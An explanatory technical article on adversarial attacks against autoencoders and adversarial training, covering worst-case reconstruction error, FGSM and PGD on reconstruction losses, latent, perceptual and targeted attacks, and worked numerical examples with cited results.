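# Adversarial training for autoencoders: FGSM and PGD attacks on the reconstruction loss and their effect on worst-case error

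## What is an autoencoder's worst-case error, and why can the average hide it?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a smaller intermediate representation. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, traces the idea to work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. Engineers use autoencoders to compress images, remove noise and flag unusual data. The copy is rarely exact, and the distance between input and output is called the reconstruction error. Training lowers the average error over a set of examples, but that average can be low even when the error is very large on particular inputs, including some that differ only slightly from inputs the network copies well. Adversarial training aims to reduce these large errors by searching near the training data for inputs that the network reconstructs badly, then training the network on them.

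### Encoder, bottleneck, decoder

The network has two halves. The encoder turns an input x, a list of n numbers such as the pixel values of an image, into a shorter list, the code. The decoder turns the code back into n numbers. Write f for the two halves together, so that f(x) is the reconstruction. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, define training as the search for the encoder and decoder that minimise the expected distance between x and f(x). The usual choice is the squared Euclidean distance,

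‖x − f(x)‖² = (x₁ − f(x)₁)² + … + (xₙ − f(x)ₙ)²,

and in practice the expectation becomes a mean over the training set. Some authors also divide by n, which changes only the scale.

Without further restriction, the network could reach zero error by passing every input through unchanged, and the code would be useless as a summary. The common remedy is a bottleneck, which is a code with fewer numbers than the input. Michelucci's example uses MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, so n = 784. With a code of 16 numbers, a reader can recognise almost every digit in the output, and 64 numbers give a much better copy. With 8 numbers, the network reconstructs some digits as the wrong ones, turning a 4 into a 9 and a 2 into something close to a 3.

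Compression is the most direct use, since the code takes less space than the image. According to *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025), current AI compression methods typically use autoencoders. The JPEG committee has made one such codec, JPEG AI, an international standard. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) lists JPEG AI's robustness to adversarial perturbations as a current research topic. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and must return the clean original.

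In anomaly detection, engineers train the network on normal data only and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. The CMS experiment at CERN does this in the hardware that decides, for each collision, whether the data should be examined further. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that the 2025 version of the experiment's AXOL1TL trigger uses the squared reconstruction error as its anomaly score. All of these users depend on how the network handles each individual input, but training controlled only the average error.

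### An adversarial input when there are no labels

For a classifier, an adversarial input is a slightly altered input that receives a different label. Böing (2023), in *Verification of Unsupervised Neural Networks*, gives the example of a turtle that an image classifier takes for a gun. An autoencoder has no labels to get wrong. In 2020, Böing, Roy and colleagues, in *Quality Guarantees for Autoencoders via Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a definition that rests on the one goal every autoencoder shares, reproducing its input. Pick a threshold τ > 0. An input x is adversarial if

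dist(x, f(x)) > τ,

where dist can be any distance between two lists of numbers. The threshold comes from the application. An anomaly detector already has one, its alarm level, and for a codec τ could be the largest distortion that a viewer will tolerate.

The definition does not require x to be a perturbed version of an original input or to resemble the training data. Only the choice of search region can impose such requirements.

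Attacks on autoencoders are a few years older than this definition. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) presented one, reported no known earlier attempt, and found autoencoders much more resistant than classifiers. Later work often measures success differently. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) defines an adversarial example as the small change to x that moves the expected reconstruction furthest from where it was. For an ordinary autoencoder, this means maximizing the output displacement, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖², where x′ is the altered input.

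Displacement and reconstruction error can come apart completely. A network that returns the same grey square for every input has zero displacement and terrible errors. A network that passes its input straight through has zero error everywhere, yet its output moves exactly as far as its input does. Close to an input that the network copies well, though, the two are tied together. By the triangle inequality,

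‖x′ − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖,

so a small change to an input with a small clean error (the error on the unmodified input) can produce a large error at x′ only if the output also moves a long way. The inequality also holds with the error at x′ and the movement of the output exchanged, so for such a change a large displacement in turn forces a large error at x′.

### The worst case needs a region

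Böing and colleagues define the worst-case error of f in a region A as the supremum, or least upper bound, of the error over every point in A:

wce(f, A) = sup { dist(x, f(x)) : x ∈ A }.

The worst-case error is usually infinite unless inputs are restricted to a region, even for a network that does its job perfectly. Suppose every data point is a pair of equal numbers, so the data lie on a diagonal line, and the code is a single number. The best linear autoencoder projects each input onto the diagonal and copies all the data exactly. It maps (t, −t) to (0, 0), with a squared error of 2t², which grows without limit as t grows. But its error on (t, t) is zero, however far that point is from the training data. The error far from the data therefore depends mostly on direction. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that linear autoencoders in general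 have such zero-error points arbitrarily far from all the data, and they found similar behaviour in experiments with non-linear networks.

Inside a closed and bounded region, the error has a finite maximum because it is a continuous function of the input. Böing uses this fact to show that a search for the maximum with a verifier (a program that proves statements about every input in a region) terminates.

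Böing and colleagues leave the choice of region to the user's judgement. For a noisy sine curve, they used a box around the curve with a width of 0.2 in every coordinate. For heartbeat recordings, they took a representative trace for each of the two main classes and added a margin of 0.25. The region needs to cover the inputs that will occur in use without including those that should produce a large error, such as the anomalies a detector is meant to catch.

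The most common region is a ball around a known input x. Its radius is the attack budget ε, the largest change an attack may make. In the ℓ∞ ball, each coordinate can change by up to ε, independently of the others. In the ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of the change can be at most ε.

The same ε allows very different changes in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. For an MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 contains changes that shift all 784 pixels by 0.1. Such a change has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An ℓ2 ball of radius 2.8 would also contain changes that flip seven pixels from black to white, which are outside the ℓ∞ ball.

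The error is also measured in a norm, which can differ from the norm that defines the region. Böing trains with the squared Euclidean error but reports worst-case errors in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest gap at any single coordinate. For a series of 35 values, an ℓ∞ error of 0.4 corresponds to a squared Euclidean error between 0.16, if only one value is off, and 5.6, if all 35 are off by 0.4. Worst-case figures from different papers are often not comparable for this reason alone.

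### What the mean leaves out

Papers tend to conflate several measures of error. The clean errors on a test set form a distribution with a mean, a median and an upper tail. The ball around each test input has its own worst-case error, and these local worst cases form another distribution. The worst-case error of a whole region is a single number, which equals the largest local worst case if the region consists of exactly the balls around the test inputs. An attack finds a bad point in a ball, but not necessarily the worst one, so the attacked error is only a lower bound on the local worst case.

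The following invented figures show one network at two stages of training, on five test inputs.

| Squared error | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, clean | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.050 | 0.06 |
| Later, clean | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.040 | 0.16 |
| Earlier, worst in ball | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.080 | 0.09 |
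| Later, worst in ball | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.90 |

The mean clean error falls by a fifth, so an engineer who looks only at the mean would keep the later network, even though its largest clean error has nearly tripled. Input 4 is more troubling because its clean error is among the lowest in the table, but a nearby input has an error of 0.90, which no statistic of the clean errors could reveal. The median local worst-case error doesn't reveal it either, since it improves from 0.08 to 0.02.

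Reconstruction errors are never negative, so the largest error among N test inputs can be as much as N times the mean. With 10,000 test images and a mean error of 0.01, one image could have an error of 100. The mean doesn't limit the error on inputs outside the test set.

Real networks have such gaps. Böing trained an autoencoder on 30-value samples of a noisy sine curve. The network should have mapped these samples back towards the clean curve, but Böing found an input near the curve whose output was far from it. Large current models have the same problem. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked the autoencoders inside image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. Some detectors of AI-generated pictures rely on these autoencoders because they assume that a generator's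 own autoencoder reconstructs its images unusually well. The attacks could change each colour value by at most one to ten brightness levels (ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255 to 10/255). They raised the reconstruction error of generated images enough to make all three detectors tested substantially worse at telling them from real photographs.

### Training on the worst nearby input

Ordinary training chooses the network's weights, θ, to make the mean clean error small. Adversarial training replaces each clean error with the largest error in the ball around that input and makes the mean of those small:

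min_θ E_x [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ‖(x + δ) − f_θ(x + δ)‖² ].

δ is the change to the input, and E_x is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2019) gives the version for classifiers, which has a label and a classification loss in place of the reconstruction error.

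The outer part of the formula is still an average, so training would directly lower the 0.252 in the table, not the 0.90. A run could make good progress on its objective and still leave one ball with a high worst-case error. The inner maximum also can't be computed exactly in a large network, so training uses the error found by a fast gradient attack such as FGSM or PGD. Running an attack at every training step adds a lot of computation. Li and colleagues put the usual overhead for classifiers at 10 to 30 times.

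### Other meanings of "adversarial"

An "adversarial autoencoder" trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell one source of data from another, as in the generative adversarial networks that *GRD-Net* (2026) describes alongside it. The "adversarial loss" of GELATO, a trigger at CERN's ATLAS experiment, also comes from a discriminator, as Giacalone explains. Unlike adversarial training, neither method searches for inputs that the network reconstructs badly.

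Many other papers place an autoencoder in front of a classifier to clean its inputs. Li and colleagues do this, and their attack maximises the classifier's loss on the cleaned image. They use reconstruction error in training only as an extra loss term on clean images, and they switched that term off for MNIST. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) places the autoencoder in front of an object detector instead.

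We can learn little about an autoencoder's worst-case error from attacks on a classifier, because an input that fools the classifier may be easy to reconstruct. In *Learning from Attacks* (2022), PGD examples aimed at a classifier cut its accuracy from about 80% to around 0.17%, but raised a variational autoencoder's loss by at most 16.41%. Examples aimed at the reconstruction visibly changed the colours of the output image, but lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about 10%.

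## How are FGSM and PGD turned against a reconstruction?

Finding the worst input in a ball is a maximisation problem with one variable for every number in the input. An MNIST digit has 784 variables, and a 512 by 512 colour photograph has 786,432. Random guesses rarely come close to the maximum in so many dimensions, so attackers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss changes as each variable changes. Backpropagation computes this gradient, just as it computes the gradient with respect to the weights during training. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights and lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

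The two standard gradient attacks, FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and PGD (projected gradient descent), come from work on image classifiers, where the loss measures how little probability the network gives to the correct label. An autoencoder has no label, so the attacker has to choose which loss to raise. There are several reasonable choices, and the worst input for one can be almost harmless for another.

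### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM with a short argument about linear functions. Close to x, a smooth loss L is almost linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g is the gradient at x. Since an ℓ∞ budget limits each δᵢ separately, the sum is largest when δᵢ is +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever gᵢ is negative, which gives

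x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Because this is a sum over all the coordinates, it can be large for an input with many coordinates even when ε is too small to see. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 gave a simple one-layer classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

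We can work out the same step on a reconstruction by hand with a small autoencoder. Its inputs are pairs of numbers x = (x₁, x₂), its code is the single number c = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, and its decoder returns f(x) = c · (0.8, 0.6). This means f projects each input onto the line through the origin in the direction u = (0.8, 0.6). For x = (1, 0.5), the code is 1.1, the output is (0.88, 0.66), and the clean error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04.

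For any input, the squared error of this network is (0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂)², the squared distance from the line. Its gradient at x is (0.24, −0.32), with signs (+, −). With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves x to (1.1, 0.4), where the error is 0.34² = 0.1156, almost three times the clean error of 0.04. The linear approximation gives 0.04 + 0.1 × (0.24 + 0.32) = 0.096, and the remaining 0.0196 comes from the curvature of the squared error. No point in the box has a larger error, because 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂ is furthest from zero at that corner.

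With an ℓ2 budget, the step that most increases the linearized loss is x′ = x + εg/‖g‖, which follows the gradient itself instead of its signs. In the example, x′ is (1.06, 0.42) and the error is 0.09.

In a deep network, one step isn't guaranteed to reach the worst corner, because the loss can rise and fall again along the way. *TriFusion-AE* (Neogi, 2025) reports FGSM attacks on a plain convolutional autoencoder for LiDAR data, which are three-dimensional laser-scanner measurements, with values up to 255. The mean squared error was 3,710 at ε = 60 but only 1,096 at ε = 70. The box at ε = 70 contains the box at ε = 60, so the true worst-case error can't have fallen. FGSM stepped past worse points that were still within its budget.

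### PGD: many steps

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) replaced FGSM's single step with several small ones and recomputed the gradient after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started the search from random points and trained classifiers on the resulting examples. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes this method, PGD, as the standard benchmark attack.

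1. Start at x, or at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point x′.
3. Move to x′ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Return to the nearest point that is inside the ball and is a valid input.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Step 4 is the projection that gives the method its name. (The "descent" is a convention, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) For an ℓ∞ ball and pixel values from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues do it one coordinate at a time:

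x′ᵢ ← min{255, xᵢ + ε, max{0, xᵢ − ε, x′ᵢ}}.

For an ℓ2 ball, the projection shrinks the whole change x′ − x to length ε if it is longer than that.

FGSM stays within its ball but can leave the range of valid inputs, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that it needs the same clipping. Clipping can weaken an attack considerably. If valid inputs in the example ran only from 0 to 1, clipping would move (1.1, 0.4) back to (1, 0.4) and reduce the error from 0.1156 to 0.0784. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black and can only get brighter, so clipping cancels any step that would darken them.

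Mądry and colleagues keep the sign in step 3 because it simplifies the choice of step size. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α, however steep the loss is, so one only has to check whether the steps together are long enough to cross the ball. The table compares the settings Mądry and colleagues used for two classifiers with those in three papers on autoencoders. Neogi attacks trained networks, as do Demchenko and colleagues. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) uses PGD to train Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The last column gives the furthest one coordinate can move, in multiples of ε.

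| Source | Budget ε | Steps | Step size | Furthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1.75ε |
| *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* | 8/255 | 10 | 0.02 | 6.4ε |
| Demchenko and colleagues | 1/255 to 10/255 | 20 | ε/10 | 2ε |
| Neogi | 0.1 to 70 | 40 | 0.01 | 4ε down to 0.006ε |

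A coordinate that starts at a random place in the box may need to move up to 2ε to reach the far side, and Demchenko and colleagues allow that distance. Neogi's steps add up to 0.4. If they are in the same units as the budget, the attacked input at ε = 70 is little more than a random point in the box. The results are consistent with this. At ε = 60, the convolutional autoencoder's error is 549 under PGD and 3,710 under FGSM, even though FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε from x. The low PGD error therefore seems to come from a weak attack and is poor evidence that the network is robust.

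Long steps can make the search jump back and forth over a peak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss under a fixed step size levels off after a few iterations, often below what a better schedule reaches. Their version of PGD begins with a step of 2ε. When progress stalls, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found so far. Standard PGD can adopt part of this method with almost no extra computation by recording the loss at every iteration and keeping the point with the highest loss instead of the last one.

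The attacker's last choice is how many times to start the search. Gradient steps lead to a nearby peak, which need not be the highest in the ball, so the attacker can restart from new random points and keep the best result. On an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one start. Using twenty starts lowered accuracy to 90.4% with 40 steps each and 89.3% with 100 steps each. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. These results are for classification loss, and a reconstruction loss could have a different landscape.

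### Three losses and their gradients

In the hand-worked example, the attack raised the perturbed-target loss, ‖x′ − f(x′)‖², which is the error between the attacked input and its own reconstruction. Böing adapted FGSM and PGD to autoencoders by following the gradient of this loss. Neogi instead replaced the label in a classifier's loss with the clean signal. This gives the clean-target loss, ‖x − f(x′)‖², which measures how badly the network restores the original from the attacked input. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, maximise the output displacement or another distance between f(x′) and f(x).

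All three gradients follow from one rule. Let J be the Jacobian of f at x′, the n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. If x′ moves by a small vector d, the output moves by about Jd. If a vector r changes by a small vector s, its squared length changes by about 2rᵀs.

For the perturbed-target loss, r = x′ − f(x′). The first term changes by d and the second by Jd, so r changes by (I − J)d, where I is the identity matrix. The loss changes by 2rᵀ(I − J)d, and its gradient is 2(I − J)ᵀr. For the clean-target loss, x is fixed, so r = x − f(x′) changes by −Jd. For the displacement, r = f(x′) − f(x) changes by Jd.

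| Loss | Gradient at x′ | In the example, at x′ = x |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed-target, ‖x′ − f(x′)‖² | 2(I − J)ᵀ(x′ − f(x′)) | (0.24, −0.32) |
| Clean-target, ‖x − f(x′)‖² | −2Jᵀ(x − f(x′)) | (0, 0) |
| Output displacement, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² | 2Jᵀ(f(x′) − f(x)) | (0, 0) |

The gradient of the output displacement is zero at x′ = x for every network, not just in the example, because the two outputs are the same there. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged. PGD also stays at x if it starts there, but any small random shift of the starting point is enough to prevent this.

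The clean-target gradient is zero at x for a different reason. In the example, the residual x − f(x) = (0.12, −0.16) is perpendicular to u, the only direction in which the output can move. To first order, then, changing the input does not change the output's distance from x. In a deep network, J is the product of the decoder's Jacobian and the encoder's, so Jᵀ(x − f(x)) is zero whenever the encoder maps x to the code that reconstructs it best. A trained encoder comes close to this, so the gradient is usually small but not zero. FGSM keeps only the gradient's signs, so it takes a full step in a direction that depends on the encoder's small remaining errors.

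The identity matrix in the first row of the table is easy to omit by mistake in code. Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, point out that the reconstruction error depends on the input layer as well as the output layer. They treat the input as a constant, which suits their purpose of explaining which features caused an error. Doing the same in an attack would change the gradient to −2Jᵀ(x′ − f(x′)). In the example, this gradient is zero at every point in the plane, so even a random start would not help, and a programmer who made this mistake could wrongly conclude that the network is perfectly robust.

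The matrices also determine what kind of change each attack tends to make. If the code has k numbers, the matrix J has rank at most k, so the clean-target and displacement gradients can point only in directions that change the code. The perturbed-target gradient can also point in directions that the encoder ignores. Changing the input in one of these directions doesn't change the output, so the attack can widen the gap between input and output by adding more of what the network already leaves out. In the example, the perturbed-target gradient is exactly twice the residual.

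### One point under different losses

For this network, all three losses are convex functions of x′, so each reaches its maximum over the ℓ∞ box at one of the four corners. Comparing the losses at these corners shows how much they can differ.

| x′ | Perturbed-target loss | Clean-target loss | Output displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), unmodified | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| (1.1, 0.4) | 0.1156 | 0.0404 | 0.0004 |
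| (1.1, 0.6) | 0.0324 | 0.0596 | 0.0196 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.0484 | 0.0596 | 0.0196 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.0036 | 0.0404 | 0.0004 |

FGSM on the perturbed-target loss finds (1.1, 0.4), the worst corner for that loss. This point raises the clean-target loss by only 1%, from 0.04 to 0.0404. The corner (1.1, 0.6) raises the clean-target loss by almost half, but its perturbed-target loss is lower than that of the unmodified input. An engineer who tested a denoiser with the perturbed-target attack would therefore wrongly conclude that no perturbation within the budget could harm it.

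PGD reaches the worst corner for the clean-target loss if it starts away from x. For example, a random start at (1.05, 0.48) has a code of 1.128, slightly above the original 1.1, so both gradient components are positive. With a step size of 0.04, the first step leads to (1.09, 0.52). The second would lead to (1.13, 0.56), but the projection pulls the first coordinate back to 1.1. The third reaches (1.1, 0.6). Over the three steps, the loss rises from 0.0408 to 0.0471, 0.0535 and 0.0596. A start with a code below 1.1 would have led to (0.9, 0.4), where the loss is the same. In a non-linear network, two such maxima would generally have different losses, which is why PGD is restarted from several random points.

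The clean-target loss and the displacement rank the corners in the same order here because they differ by a constant, the clean error of 0.04. In general, their gradients differ by −2Jᵀ(x − f(x)), which is small if the network reconstructs x well or if the encoder's code for x is nearly optimal. An attack on one will therefore often work on the other. The perturbed-target loss needs its own attack. A low error under attack is informative only if the attack was maximising that same error.

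### Attacks on the code

A latent attack searches the ball for the input x′ whose code is furthest from the original code, maximising ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, where E is the encoder. Each step takes less computation because the search doesn't use the decoder. As with output displacement, the search has to start away from x, because the distance is at its minimum there. Ramanaik and colleagues use the latent attack and the output-displacement attack as baselines. Their own method combines distances inside the network with the distance at the output to counter vanishing gradients.

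Demchenko and colleagues use a latent attack to make generated images harder to reconstruct. They reason that the largest shifts in the code move it outside the set of codes the decoder learned to handle. A distant code tends to produce a large error, but it doesn't always. In the two-number example, u has length 1, so the distance between two codes equals the distance between their outputs. A latent attack ends at (1.1, 0.6) or (0.9, 0.4), depending on the random start. At (1.1, 0.6), the network reconstructs its input better than before the attack.

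An attack can also skip the encoder and perturb the code directly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) does this with PGD on several variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The attacks badly damaged the decoded images. However, they test only the decoder. The altered code may not correspond to any input near x, so the result doesn't measure the worst-case error in a ball around x.

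### Attacks on perceptual distance

Squared error is a poor guide to what people see. Making a whole photograph slightly brighter can cost as much as garbling a face in one corner. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a common alternative. It passes both images through a network trained for image recognition and compares their internal activations. Its value is differentiable, so PGD can maximise it in the same way as a squared error. The second attack by Demchenko and colleagues maximises

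LPIPS(x′, f(x′)),

the perceptual counterpart of the perturbed-target loss. They point out that any other differentiable distance could take its place. The gradient again has two parts, since x′ enters both directly and through f. For a general distance D(a, b) it is ∇ₐD + Jᵀ∇_bD, evaluated at a = x′ and b = f(x′), and choosing the squared Euclidean distance gives back 2(I − J)ᵀ(x′ − f(x′)).

This attack's loss is perceptual, but its budget is still an ℓ∞ ball, which keeps the change to the input hard to see while the attack searches for a visibly wrong reconstruction. Other work uses perceptual measures only for scoring. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* reports LPIPS alongside SSIM, an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. If an attack maximises squared error but is scored with LPIPS, the score may understate the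 perceptual damage possible within the same budget.

### Attacks that aim for another image

A targeted attack pulls the reconstruction towards an image t that the attacker has chosen, whereas the attacks so far push it away from something. It might make a slightly altered 4 come out as a 9. The obvious method minimises ‖t − f(x′)‖². Its gradient is the clean-target gradient with t in place of x, and PGD steps against it instead of along it. The bottleneck limits what such an attack can achieve. In the example, inputs within the budget have codes between 0.96 and 1.24, so every reachable output lies on a short segment of the line, whatever t is.

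The 2016 attack in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* was of this kind. Minimising the distance between output and target merely blurred the reconstruction. The attack that worked matched codes instead. It minimised

Δ(E(x + δ), E(t)) + C‖δ‖,

subject to x + δ being a valid image. Δ is the Euclidean distance between codes for ordinary autoencoders. For variational ones it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. There is no fixed budget here. The constant C sets the price of changing the input, and the experiment ran through 100 values of it for each of 25 pairs of original and target images. The data were MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

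Input changes of the size that fools a classifier barely affected the reconstructions. To get an output very close to the target, the attack had to distort the input heavily, although tuning C by hand produced some inputs that still resembled the original and whose outputs approached the target. Between these extremes, similarity to the target increased nearly linearly with distortion. Variational autoencoders resisted the attack slightly more than ordinary ones, and networks trained on MNIST resisted it much more than those trained on SVHN.

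The paper attributes part of the autoencoders' greater resistance to the classifier's last layer, which converts scores into class probabilities. As the distortion grows, the wrong class's score rises steadily, with the same near-linear trade-off as in the autoencoders, but its probability jumps suddenly. A modest change in the scores can therefore change the label, whereas an autoencoder's output has no such threshold.

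Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) soon widened the choice of targeted methods with three attacks in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*. The first perturbs the input so that its code matches the target image's code. The second attacks the output by using the variational autoencoder's own training loss, with the target image as the desired reconstruction. The third attaches a classifier to the encoder and fools that classifier, which changes the code indirectly. They demonstrated all three on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

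Targeted attacks matter if the concern is that a codec could deliver a different picture from the one sent. They are weak evidence about the worst-case error, because a reconstruction can be very bad without resembling the attacker's target image. The resistance measured in 2016 was to targeted attacks, which have a much more demanding goal than FGSM and PGD do when used only to raise the error.

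## How are attacked inputs used in training, and what should the network reconstruct?

Adversarial training runs the attack on every batch, using the network's current weights, and trains the network on the results. The training setup must specify whether to include clean inputs and how many steps each attack takes. For autoencoders, it must also specify the reconstruction target. A classifier can keep the label "turtle" for a slightly altered photograph of a turtle, but an autoencoder that receives an attacked input x′ could be trained to reconstruct either x′ or the original x.

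### The training loop

```
for each batch of inputs x:
    x′ ← attack(x, θ, ε)             # FGSM or PGD on the current weights θ
    hold x′ fixed
    t ← x′ or t ← x                  # perturbed target or clean target
    loss ← batch mean of ‖t − f_θ(x′)‖²
    θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ loss             # η is the learning rate
```

The attack has to run again on each batch because every update changes which inputs produce a high loss. If the attacked inputs were all prepared before training, the network would soon have a low loss on most of them. The attack should maximise the same loss that the update minimises, with the same target t.

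Holding x′ fixed needs a justification. The attack used θ to find x′, so a change in θ would also move x′. By the chain rule, the full derivative of the loss is

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂x′)(dx′/dθ),

and the loop drops the second term. If x′ is exactly the worst point in the ball, that term is zero. At a maximum inside the ball, ∂L/∂x′ vanishes. At a maximum on the boundary, x′ can only slide along the boundary, which to first order doesn't change the loss. Danskin's theorem makes this precise. If L is continuously differentiable in θ and a single x′ attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient with x′ held at that point. In the two-number example from the attacks above, the worst corner for x = (1, 0.5) is (1.1, 0.4). It remains the worst corner when training rotates the network's line slightly, so holding it fixed loses nothing.

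Real attacks rarely find the exact maximum, and networks with ReLU units are not continuously differentiable because their output has kinks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that PGD's endpoint is at least the worst point in some smaller region around it. Applied to that region, the theorem supports an update against an attacker confined to it, so training still makes progress on the inputs that PGD finds. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the attack stops far short of the maximum, and adds that practitioners usually stop the attack early. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports that, in practice, training works better when the attack inside the loop is stronger.

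Even if an attack finds an exact maximum of the loss, a gradient descent step at that point can raise the worst-case loss when other points tie with it, however small the learning rate. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) showed this with a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem.

The two-number autoencoder shows how this happens. The unit vector v = (0.6, −0.8) is perpendicular to its line, and an extra decoder weight b, which starts at 0, adds b·v to every output. The input (0.8, 0.6) lies on the line. With ε = 0.1, the corners (0.9, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7) tie for the largest squared error, 0.0196, with residuals of +0.14 and −0.14 along v. A gradient step at (0.9, 0.5) increases b. If b becomes 0.02, the error there falls to 0.0144, but the error at (0.7, 0.7) rises to 0.0256. The step has raised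 the worst-case error, which was lowest at b = 0.

Near-ties of this kind should be common in autoencoders because, around an input that the network copies exactly, the error at x + δ and at x − δ is the same to leading order. Random starts help, since PGD then sometimes ends at one corner and sometimes at the other, and their opposite effects on the weights cancel over many updates. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update direction. On CIFAR10 classifiers it improved robustness faster early in training, but ordinary PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using averages over the batch. They note that current theory can't explain this exception.

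### Attacked inputs only, or a mixture?

Mądry and colleagues replace every clean input with its attacked version. In principle, this also controls the clean error, because the unmodified x is in its own ball and its error can't exceed the worst error there. But FGSM and PGD tend to end at the edge of the ball, so the network may never see x during training.

Many implementations therefore keep some clean inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum of two losses,

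w · (loss on x) + (1 − w) · (loss on x′),

and Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, give 0.5 as the usual value of w. Splitting the batch is cheaper. Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, trained networks that turn a blurred photograph into a sharp one. They attacked half of each batch with FGSM, left the other half alone and added the two losses. The aim was to avoid overfitting to attacked inputs and keep reasonable results on unmodified ones. Averaged over many batches, an even split has the same objective as w = 0.5. Each input supplies only one of the two terms at a time, so the gradient is noisier, but the attack has half as many inputs to process.

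*Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (2024) argues that a codec's output must stay close to the original image, whereas a classifier only has to get the label right. This is a reason to keep clean images when training a codec, and the paper added PGD images to the training set without removing the clean ones.

Mixing did not remove the cost on clean inputs in either case. The compression paper measures a rate–distortion cost, which combines file size with image error. After fine-tuning against attacks on image quality, this cost fell by 95.5% on attacked images but rose by 54.3% on the originals. Agnihotri and colleagues report a fall in the clean PSNR, a logarithmic measure of image quality, for all three of their main networks:

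| Network | Ordinary training | Half of each batch attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 dB | 30.25 dB |
| Baseline | 32.48 dB | 30.37 dB |
| NAFNet | 32.87 dB | 29.91 dB |

A 3 dB drop corresponds to twice the mean squared error, so NAFNet's error on clean inputs roughly doubled. Neither result shows how much training on clean inputs helped, since that would require a comparison with a network trained only on attacked inputs.

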